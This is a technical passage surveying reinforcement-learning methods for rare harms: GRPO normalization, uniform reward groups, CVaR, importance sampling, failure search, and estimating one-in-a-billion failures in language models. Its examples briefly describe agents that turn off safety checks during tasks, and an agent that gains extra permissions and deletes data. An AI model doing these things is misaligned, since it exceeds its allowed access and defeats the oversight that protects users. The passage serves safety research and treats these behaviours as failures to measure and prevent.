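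Normalization can also magnify trivial differences in reward. If all 16 answers cause a harm of 100 and one gets a bonus of 0.01 for being brief, that answer's advantage is +3.87, so training teaches the model to be brief while doing harm. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this problem in language-model agents that seldom succeeded at long tasks and received a small extra reward for accurate predictions. In groups where every attempt failed, only this extra reward differed between attempts, and normalization gave it as much weight as a difference in task reward. Training collapsed, but it went well when the researchers only subtracted the mean.

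Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, leaves out the division for all prompts, so the advantage again depends on the size of the harm. Other parts of the training can still limit the effect of that size. For example, Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, capped the total size of each gradient at 0.1. If a harm of 10 already reaches such a cap, a harm of 1,000 can't have a larger effect.

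Pang and colleagues used the amplification of rare failures to train a model with 7 billion weights. Each update used only two mathematics prompts, one that the model usually failed and one that it usually solved. Training reinforced the rare successes on the first and discouraged the rare failures on the second. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts was 22.2%, compared with 16.8% when they chose the two prompts by a common rule based on variance. This is some evidence that a model learns something useful from lone failures. But "rare" here meant about one in eight, and the researchers picked prompts where they had already seen the model fail.

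### How often groups produce no update

Groups with equal rewards are common. In a standard run on mathematics problems with eight answers per group, Yu and colleagues found that 58.8% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with equal rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training, because as a model improves, more groups contain only correct answers. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found rates of 28 to 45% across five model sizes, also in mathematics. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that up to 80% of prompts gave no update when models were learning to use software tools, often because every answer was right.

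The same problem occurs in safety training when every answer in a group is unsafe. Chen and colleagues trained models on harmful prompts with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. In half of their groups of eight answers, all eight were unsafe and so received the same reward of 0.

Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups of eight attempts contain only failures when the success rate is below 8.3%. The same formula gives 4.2% for groups of 16. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model on programming problems for different lengths of time before starting reinforcement learning. The longest fine-tuning gave the highest success rate at the start, 18.7% compared with 15.1% for the shortest, but the worst results later. During reinforcement learning, its chance of solving a problem within ten attempts peaked at 48%, compared with 81% for the shortest. The longer fine-tuning had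 made the model's answers less varied, and its success rate fell to 2% by step 200 in one run. Adding a KL penalty did not fix this. A larger model whose success rate stayed well above the threshold did not have this problem.

The same arithmetic applies to harms. If fewer than 4.2% of answers are safe, most groups of 16 contain only harmful answers, and the model may be stuck. Training also slows down when fewer than 4.2% of answers are harmful, because most groups are then entirely harmless, but by that point harm is already uncommon. Whether the remaining harm is acceptable depends on how bad it is and how many people use the model.

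### Remedies for uniform groups

Most proposed remedies come from work on mathematics and programming, where the problem is that correct answers are rare or computing time is wasted. Some would help with rare harms, but others would make matters worse.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and discards the groups that are all correct or all incorrect. This loses no training signal about harm, because those groups provided none, and it keeps every group with a single failure. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) points out, however, that a group with identical outcomes can pass the filter if the filter checks a total reward that includes small bonuses. The brief harmful answer in the example above would pass such a filter.

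Other methods save time by predicting which prompts will be uninformative. Liu and colleagues skip a prompt if all its answers were right in the last one or two passes through the data. In their tool-use tasks, prompts whose answers were all correct in one pass had all correct answers in the next more than 80% of the time. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, sample some trial answers to each prompt, then generate the remaining answers for prompts with mixed results. With large groups, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many answers as this method to reach the same accuracy in mathematics.

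Such a method would be a poor choice for rare harms. Kim and colleagues permanently remove a prompt when all its trial answers are correct. With 16 trial answers and a failure rate of one in 1,000, the prompt is removed on the first try 98.4% of the time. Even if one of the 16 fails, the success rate is 94%, and the method skips prompts above 75%, so it would discard the failure that safety training needs. The risk is reasonable in mathematics, because 81% of the problems a model had fully solved in one pass were still fully solved in the next, and a missed mistake does little harm.

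He et al. instead add imaginary rewards, which belong to no actual answer, to change the mean and standard deviation of uniform groups. If 16 answers all have a reward of 0 and the program adds one imaginary reward of 0.1, each real answer gets an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 have a reward of 1 and the imaginary one is 0.5, each gets +0.25. The method cut the share of uniform groups without an update to between 11 and 18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. If every answer in a group were harmful, the method would again make those answers less likely, but it wouldn't indicate which answers would be better. If every answer were harmless, it would reinforce them all, so it couldn't identify a harm that none of them contained.

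*Save Your Saturated Data* examines a similar idea, adding artificial samples with a reward of 0 to groups in which every answer is right. Adding more of these samples increases the advantage of each right answer, but larger advantages did not improve performance.

Supplying a better answer from outside can also produce an update from a uniform group. Chen and colleagues give the model a written safe answer to each harmful prompt and train it to reproduce that answer alongside GRPO. Their full method, Beacon, also changes the rewards, favors answers with the largest differences in advantage, and applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts. The table shows an average error over four tests, three for harmful answers and one for refusals of harmless requests.

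| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 6.3% |

Ordinary GRPO made the smallest model slightly worse overall, mainly because harmful answers on one test rose from 8% to 32%. Beacon did better in every case, but it changed so many things at once that the contribution of the safe answers can't be determined from the table. The method suits prompts that a model nearly always answers harmfully and that the trainers already know about. If a model answers safely 9,999 times in 10,000, one more safe answer provides little information about the rare harmful one.

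Written criticism can play a similar part. In Song and colleagues' method, a model answers, reads a critique, and tries again. If all the second attempts are right, subtracting their own mean reward leaves no update, so the program subtracts the mean reward of the first attempts instead. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy on the first attempt reached 80%, compared with 37% for ordinary GRPO. Subtracting the first attempts' mean should also work for a prompt whose first answers are all harmful, provided the critique leads to safe second answers.

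For rare harms, the most promising of these ideas may be to score the steps an agent takes as well as the outcome. *RLVP* (2026) proposes penalizing bad steps so that rewards can differ within a group even when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Suppose 16 agents finish a task without harm, but three of them turned off a safety check along the way. Penalizing that step gives each of the three an advantage of −2.08. Near misses of this kind are usually much more frequent than the harm itself. However, the method works only if the designer knows which steps are dangerous and some agents take them during training.

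### How noise grows as a harm becomes rarer

Even when no remedy discards them, rare events make for unreliable updates. Song and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the average update in some direction, and the noise is the typical size (the root mean square) of the update from a single answer. If only an event of probability f brings any reward, both the average and the mean square are proportional to f. The noise is the square root of the mean square, so the ratio is at most

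f / √f = √f

The number of answers needed to tell whether the average update is positive or negative is roughly one divided by the square of this ratio, or 1/f. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is at most 0.01, so training needs on the order of 10,000 answers. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies the signal and the noise equally.

Song and colleagues were considering rare successes, but their proof does not require the reward to be positive. It does assume that all other answers get a reward of zero, whereas a real model also gets rewards for being helpful, accurate or brief, which add noise. A larger penalty can then make the harm stand out from the other rewards, but only up to the same limit of √f.

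The bound implies that learning slows but doesn't stop. In the two-answer case, each failure lowers the log-odds of the harmful answer by about the same amount, so halving the failure rate takes about the same number of failures each time. But after each halving, the model must give twice as many answers to produce that many failures. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 therefore takes about 100 times as many answers as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

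### Rare answers that the sample misses

A mixed group can also miss a rare answer, because common successes and failures are enough to produce an update. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens to rare *correct* answers, such as an unusual way of solving a problem. Let s be the chance that an answer is correct, and t the chance that it is correct in the unusual way. The probability that a group of G answers produces an update without including the unusual solution is

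(1 − t)^G − (s − t)^G − (1 − s)^G

With s = 0.5 and t = 0.02, this probability is 48% for groups of 2, 84% for groups of 8, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution. Medium-sized groups, which are the most common in practice, are the most likely to reinforce the usual solutions and make the rare one less probable, even though it is correct.

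Training runs showed a similar pattern. The researchers gave a 7-billion-weight model 256 attempts at each mathematics problem. It solved 75.0% of the problems at least once after training with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. Accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily with group size, from 36.2% to 39.2%.

This result is partly reassuring for harms, because a rare harmful answer that no group includes also tends to lose probability when training reinforces the harmless answers around it. But this is only a side effect, and because all answers share the same weights, a harmful answer that closely resembles a rewarded one could become more likely instead. Making groups large enough to reliably include the harm is also impractical. If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, a group needs about 6,900 answers for an even chance of containing one.

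The remedy in *F-GRPO* would weaken the training signal from a rare harmful answer. It multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − success rate)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5, so that prompts the model already solves have less influence. With groups of eight, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. But if a group has one harmful answer and 15 harmless ones, its success rate is 94%, and the harmful answer's advantage would shrink from −3.87 to −0.97. A lone success among 15 failures would keep 97% of its advantage.

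## Training methods that give rare harms more weight

An agent can learn exactly how likely and how large a harm is and still accept it. Suppose a risky action gains 0.2 every time but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100, while a safe action always gives 0. The risky action averages 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1, so an agent trained to maximize its average reward should always take it. It will then cause the harm about once per thousand choices, and more experience or a better memory would not change its preference.

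If the designer finds this unacceptable, the problem is the objective, the quantity that training maximizes. The simplest correction is to increase the penalty. If it is more than 200, the risky action's average reward is negative and the agent prefers the safe action. But the designer has to know the right number, and clipping or normalization can keep the full penalty from reaching the agent. A designer may also think 100 is the right size for the loss and still be unwilling to run the risk, as a small firm might refuse a bet that is profitable on average but could bankrupt it.

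### Averaging only the worst outcomes

A common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Out of 1,000 outcomes of the risky action, the worst 10 are typically one of −99.8 and nine of +0.2, which average −9.8. The safe action still gives 0, so it scores higher.

| Outcomes that count | Value of the risky action | Better action |
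|---|---|---|
| All | +0.1 | Risky |
| Worst 50% | 0 | Equal |
| Worst 5% | −1.8 | Safe |
| Worst 1% | −9.8 | Safe |
| Worst 0.1% | −99.8 | Safe |

CVaR does not guarantee caution about very rare events. If an action has a steady gain g and causes a harm of size H with probability p, its average value over the worst share c of outcomes is g − pH/c, provided c is at least p. The agent refuses the action only if c is below pH/g, which is 0.5 here. If the harm happened once in a million times, c would have to be below 0.0005, so an agent trained on the worst 1% of outcomes would still take the action.

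The result also depends on what counts as one outcome. Designers usually apply CVaR to the total reward of an episode, a complete run of the task. If an episode contained 10,000 risky choices, the average total would be +1,000, and even the worst 1% of episodes would average about +66, so the agent would take the risk. That is reasonable if the losses add up, but not if the first loss makes any further reward impossible.

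The distributional agents described earlier could estimate CVaR from their lowest quantiles, if they had enough of them. The more common method is a policy gradient. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version. The agent completes a batch of episodes and discards all but the worst share c. For each remaining episode, the error is

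R − (return at the edge of the worst share)

where R is the episode's total reward, or return. The return at the edge takes the place of the baseline.

Suppose a batch contains 400 single choices, half of them risky, and c is 1%. About 82% of such batches contain no harm. Their four worst returns are 0, so the error is zero and the policy stays the same. Ordinary training would reinforce the risky action in these batches, because it earned 0.2 more each time. In the other 18%, the CVaR method strongly discourages the risky action. The agent therefore stops learning from the small gains that made the risky action attractive.

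CVaR corrects an agent that accepts a known risk, but it makes a shortage of experience worse because it trains on only a share of the episodes. With a share of 1%, training uses one episode in 100.

### When training ignores success

Training on the worst episodes can also prevent an agent from learning what to do instead. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it with a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The short route has the higher average return, but the longer route does better in the worst 5% of episodes.

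Standard CVaR training failed to learn the longer route. In some batches the agent took it in up to half of the episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In the worst episodes of most batches, the agent wandered around without meeting a guard or reaching the target. These episodes all had a return of −32, so every error was zero and there was no update. The same happens in group-relative training when all outcomes are equal, however bad they are.

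Larger batches would not help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if more than the chosen share of episodes tie for the lowest return, the chance of escaping the trap shrinks exponentially as the batch grows. With 400 episodes per batch, a chosen share of 5% and a quarter of episodes tied for lowest, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in 10 million.

Two changes fixed the problem. Training began by counting all episodes and gradually narrowed to the worst 5%. Meanwhile, a sampler made guards and high fees more frequent, and a correction reduced the weight of those episodes. The agent learned the short route with the gradual narrowing alone, and still failed to learn from successful episodes with the sampler alone. It learned the long route only with both, because it needed to see successful behavior and dangerous conditions at the same time.

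The same combination worked in a driving game, where the agent followed an erratic driver who braked hard in 0.2% of decisions. It reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. Standard CVaR training did worse on this measure than training on the plain average. In a third task, allocating servers to user requests, the agent trained with standard CVaR kept eight servers running at all times. The agent trained with the combined method ran five and added more when demand peaked.

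*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) reviews several other remedies, which let every episode contribute. One of them, return capping, lowers every return above a threshold to that threshold and then maximizes the ordinary average. With a threshold of 0 in the opening example, the gains of 0.2 count as 0 and the risky action averages about −0.1, so the safe action has the higher average. The right threshold depends on the best policy, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

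Luo and Delage instead add a second term to the objective, the average of the quantiles in the worst share of outcomes. This average equals CVaR, but an agent can learn quantiles step by step from all its data, including successful episodes. In their tests, agents trained with both terms needed far fewer samples than agents trained with the standard method. Because an agent often needs to be cautious only in certain places, *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable cautious one. Most of the behavior can then come from ordinary training.

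These remedies improve learning without changing what CVaR asks for, which suggests that the failures came from discarding data and not from caution itself.

Giving rare outcomes more weight does not always make an agent more careful. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective for generative models so that rare *high* rewards count for more. In a maze task, the method learned from starting policies that succeeded only 0.01% of the time, where training on average reward failed. It changes only how the advantage is calculated. A single success among 16 answers gets an advantage of +0.94, while a single failure among 16 gets only −0.06. For safety training, the objective would have to give more weight to rare low rewards instead.

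### Making the harm more frequent

When the objective is right but the harm hardly ever occurs, a designer with a simulator can make it happen more often. Training on the altered frequencies would exaggerate the danger, so the program corrects each outcome with an importance weight, its true probability divided by its simulated probability. For any quantity f,

true average of f = simulated average of f × (true probability / simulated probability)

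Suppose the simulator raises the probability of harm from 1/1000 to 1/2. A harm then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a harmless outcome gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In the opening example, the weighted average is

0.5 × 0.002 × (−99.8) + 0.5 × 1.998 × 0.2 = +0.1

which is the true average. The agent has now experienced the harm hundreds of times and still prefers the risky action, because importance sampling changes the supply of experience and leaves the objective alone.

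The altered simulation makes the estimate more precise. If we count only the loss of 100 and ignore the gain, the loss per trial in ordinary experience averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 3.16. Estimating that average to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 100,000 trials. In the altered simulation, the harm happens half the time and each one counts as a loss of 0.2. The average is still 0.1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.1, so 100 trials are enough.

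Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built these weights into temporal-difference learning. They considered events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a broken network link or a gust of wind. The designer must know the event's true probability and be able to change it in a simulator. With w as the importance weight, the prediction error becomes

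δ = w(r + γV(next)) − V(now)

In the earlier example with H = 100, p = 1/1000 and V at −0.1, a harm produces an error of −99.9 under ordinary sampling. If the harm is simulated in half of trials, the error is 0.002 × (−100) + 0.1 = −0.1 after a harm and +0.1 after a harmless trial. With the step size still at 0.1, the long-run standard deviation of V falls from 0.73 to 0.023. V therefore stays close to the right value, although the size of the harm and the form of the learning rule are unchanged.

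The method also estimates what share of a situation's value comes from the rare event and simulates the event in about that proportion. In one test, an event with a probability of 1/1000 brought a reward of about 10,000. Frank and colleagues' method was more accurate than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though they gave the latter 2,300 times as many steps of experience.

In a second test, the agent estimated the value of a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once every four years. The method raised the daily probability of a failure somewhere in the network from about 0.009 to 0.155, and its estimates settled quickly. The ordinary learner's estimates varied widely and settled slowly because failures were rare. They eventually reached the same value, so the learner had not stopped learning.

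Frank and colleagues kept the policy fixed in both tests, so they showed how to predict the harm from rare events but not how to avoid them. *FIRE* (2022) extends the approach to Q-learning, which also learns which action to choose. The paper applies it to managing migrations in edge computing, where the rare events are failures.

### When the weights explode

Importance sampling can also make an estimate much worse. Suppose the harm of 100 can happen in two ways, each with a probability of 1/2000. The designer knows about the first and raises its probability to 1/2, but the altered simulation happens to lower the second's probability to one in a million. If the harm then happens in the second way, it has a weight of 500 and counts as a loss of 50,000.

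The estimate is still correct on average, but the standard deviation per trial rises to about 50, compared with 3.16 for ordinary sampling. A run of 10,000 trials also has a 99% chance of never including the second kind of harm. Such a run gives a steady estimate of about 0.05, half the true loss, with no sign of the error. If the altered simulation could never produce the second kind of harm, the estimate would be wrong no matter how long the run was.

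Long sequences cause a similar problem, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. Over 50 steps, the product is about 9,100 if each step has a weight of 1.2 and about 0.000014 if each has a weight of 0.8.

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) used weights to estimate how an agent would perform if an attacker tampered with its observations. The weights could shrink to almost nothing or grow enormous, because the agent under attack behaved so differently from the one that had collected the data. To control this, they increased the strength of the simulated attack gradually, computed weights over short stretches of an episode, and used estimators that are less noisy but somewhat biased. In one version, they also capped the weights.

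Limits on weights can unintentionally change the objective. Greenberg and colleagues kept their weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. Under the same limits, the harm in the opening example would have a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.002. The risky action would then appear to average about −9.8, so an agent trained on the plain average would refuse it. This happens to nearly match the result of CVaR with a share of 1%, but it comes from the limits and would change with the simulated frequency of the harm.

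### Searching for failures

A designer often doesn't know which conditions are dangerous and has to find them first. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes to stand. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even a test of 100,000 episodes could easily have found no failures.

They trained a second network to predict from the starting conditions whether the agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier versions, which had failed more often. They then drew many random starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

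| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These figures are medians over five agents. Restarting the humanoid from positions that had caused falls during training took a median of 10,000 episodes, so a record of past failures was much less useful than a network that generalized from them. The approach assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. It could miss a new kind of failure that appears only late in training.

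To estimate how often failures occur, and not just find them, Uesato and colleagues chose dangerous starting positions more often and used importance weights to correct for the oversampling. They prove that the estimate is most precise when each position's frequency is raised in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. If one position is 100 times as dangerous as another, its frequency should be raised only ten times as much. Inaccurate predictions of these probabilities make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as every dangerous position has some chance of being chosen.

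*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended this idea to systems in which a failure builds up over many steps. Its sampler learns which disturbances to introduce at each step, using algorithms that resemble ordinary reinforcement learning.

All this work measures how often an agent fails. The agent's weights do not change during the tests, so it is as dangerous afterward as before. Uesato and colleagues note that a designer could add the failures to the training data, but they did not test whether this makes the agent safer.

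### Training a robot on its remaining failures

He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They used a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, that could already walk over uneven ground. It failed at a rate of 3.58 in 10,000, so 10,000 randomly chosen trials would provide only three or four failures to learn from.

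Researchers trained a small network to score how likely a robot was to fail on a given piece of terrain, and used the scores to choose difficult terrain for further training. They corrected for this choice by redrawing training examples in proportion to the examples' importance weights. This training produced a specialist policy for dangerous situations. A gate selected that policy when the predicted risk exceeded a threshold and the original policy otherwise.

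| Training | Failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 3.58 |
| Random terrain, best of three rounds | 3.57 |
| Random terrain, with the gate | 3.38 |
| Chosen terrain and gate, three rounds | 2.48 |
| Chosen terrain and gate, six rounds | 2.43 |
| The same policies, with a lower gate threshold | 1.47 |

Practice on chosen terrain cut failures by about a third, while more random practice barely reduced them. We would expect this if the robot had stopped improving because it rarely encountered its remaining failures. But the two training programs also used different settings and accumulated different amounts of data, so the choice of terrain may not explain the whole difference. Nearly half of the total reduction came from lowering the threshold so that the robot used the specialist more often, a change that involved no further learning by either policy.

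A second experiment gives a fairer comparison because both conditions used the same training settings per round and neither used a gate. Simulated robot arms stacked cubes and inserted pegs while forces pushed on them. After 12 rounds, the failure rate had fallen from 5.84% to 2.34% with chosen forces and to 3.36% with random ones. Random practice helped a great deal here, probably because failures were more than 100 times as common as in the walking task.

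Concentrating training on failures can damage ordinary behavior. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robots that follow instructions, the specialist alone failed 2.13% of the time, compared with 1.87% for the original policy. The two together failed 1.40% of the time, although their advantage over random practice with a gate could be due to chance. A study by He and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simple classification problem. Training on ten kinds of exception instead of one raised accuracy on the other nine from 45% to 77%, but covering fewer kinds of ordinary example lowered accuracy on those from 92% to 71%. Importance weights can't fix this, because they only change the influence of examples already in the training data.

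### Language-model events as rare as one in a billion

Some language model failures come from the random choice of words, not from an unusual prompt. If a model has a billion users, a failure with a probability of one in a billion can still happen many times. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure such probabilities for a fixed prompt.

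Their method makes a copy of the model and adjusts its weights until the event becomes common. It samples answers from the copy and multiplies each occurrence of the event by an importance weight, the original model's probability of that answer divided by the copy's. If the copy produces the event with probability z, the variance of an estimate from N answers, relative to the square of the true probability, is

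(1/N) × [(1 − z)/z + D/z]

D measures how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of the different answers that contain the event. The first term is small when the event is common in the copy. The second term can be very large if the copy learns one way of producing the event but not the others, as in the example of two kinds of harm. To prevent this, a penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and the program strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

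The copy can learn almost nothing from the event itself at first, so training uses a substitute signal. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of the delete command, which every such failure includes. The signal may also cover harmless cases, because the final count leaves them out. Missing some of the ways to fail is much worse, because the copy may then rarely produce those failures.

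Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, most of them the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in the answer. They could calculate reliable reference probabilities for these events from the model's own next-word predictions. With GPT-2 Small, answers of 50 tokens, and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 answers to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less computation. For an event with a probability of about one in 400, it used about 59 times more, because ordinary sampling already needed little computation.

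The gains were smaller when several words had to appear together. For the rarest combination of three words in any order, which had a probability of about one in 270,000, the method reduced computation by a factor of 11. Both models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, and the events were only stand-ins for failures. The method also can't detect a way of failing that the copy never produces, so its estimate may be too low even when it is steady.

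The altered copy is designed to fail more often, and the original model is left unchanged. A developer could use the copy's failures as training examples for the original, but would have to decide how much weight to give them. With exact importance weights and training on average reward, a one-in-a-billion harm would outweigh a steady gain of 0.2 only if its size were greater than 200 million. Without the weights, training would treat the harm as common, which might remove it but could also make the model refuse harmless requests.
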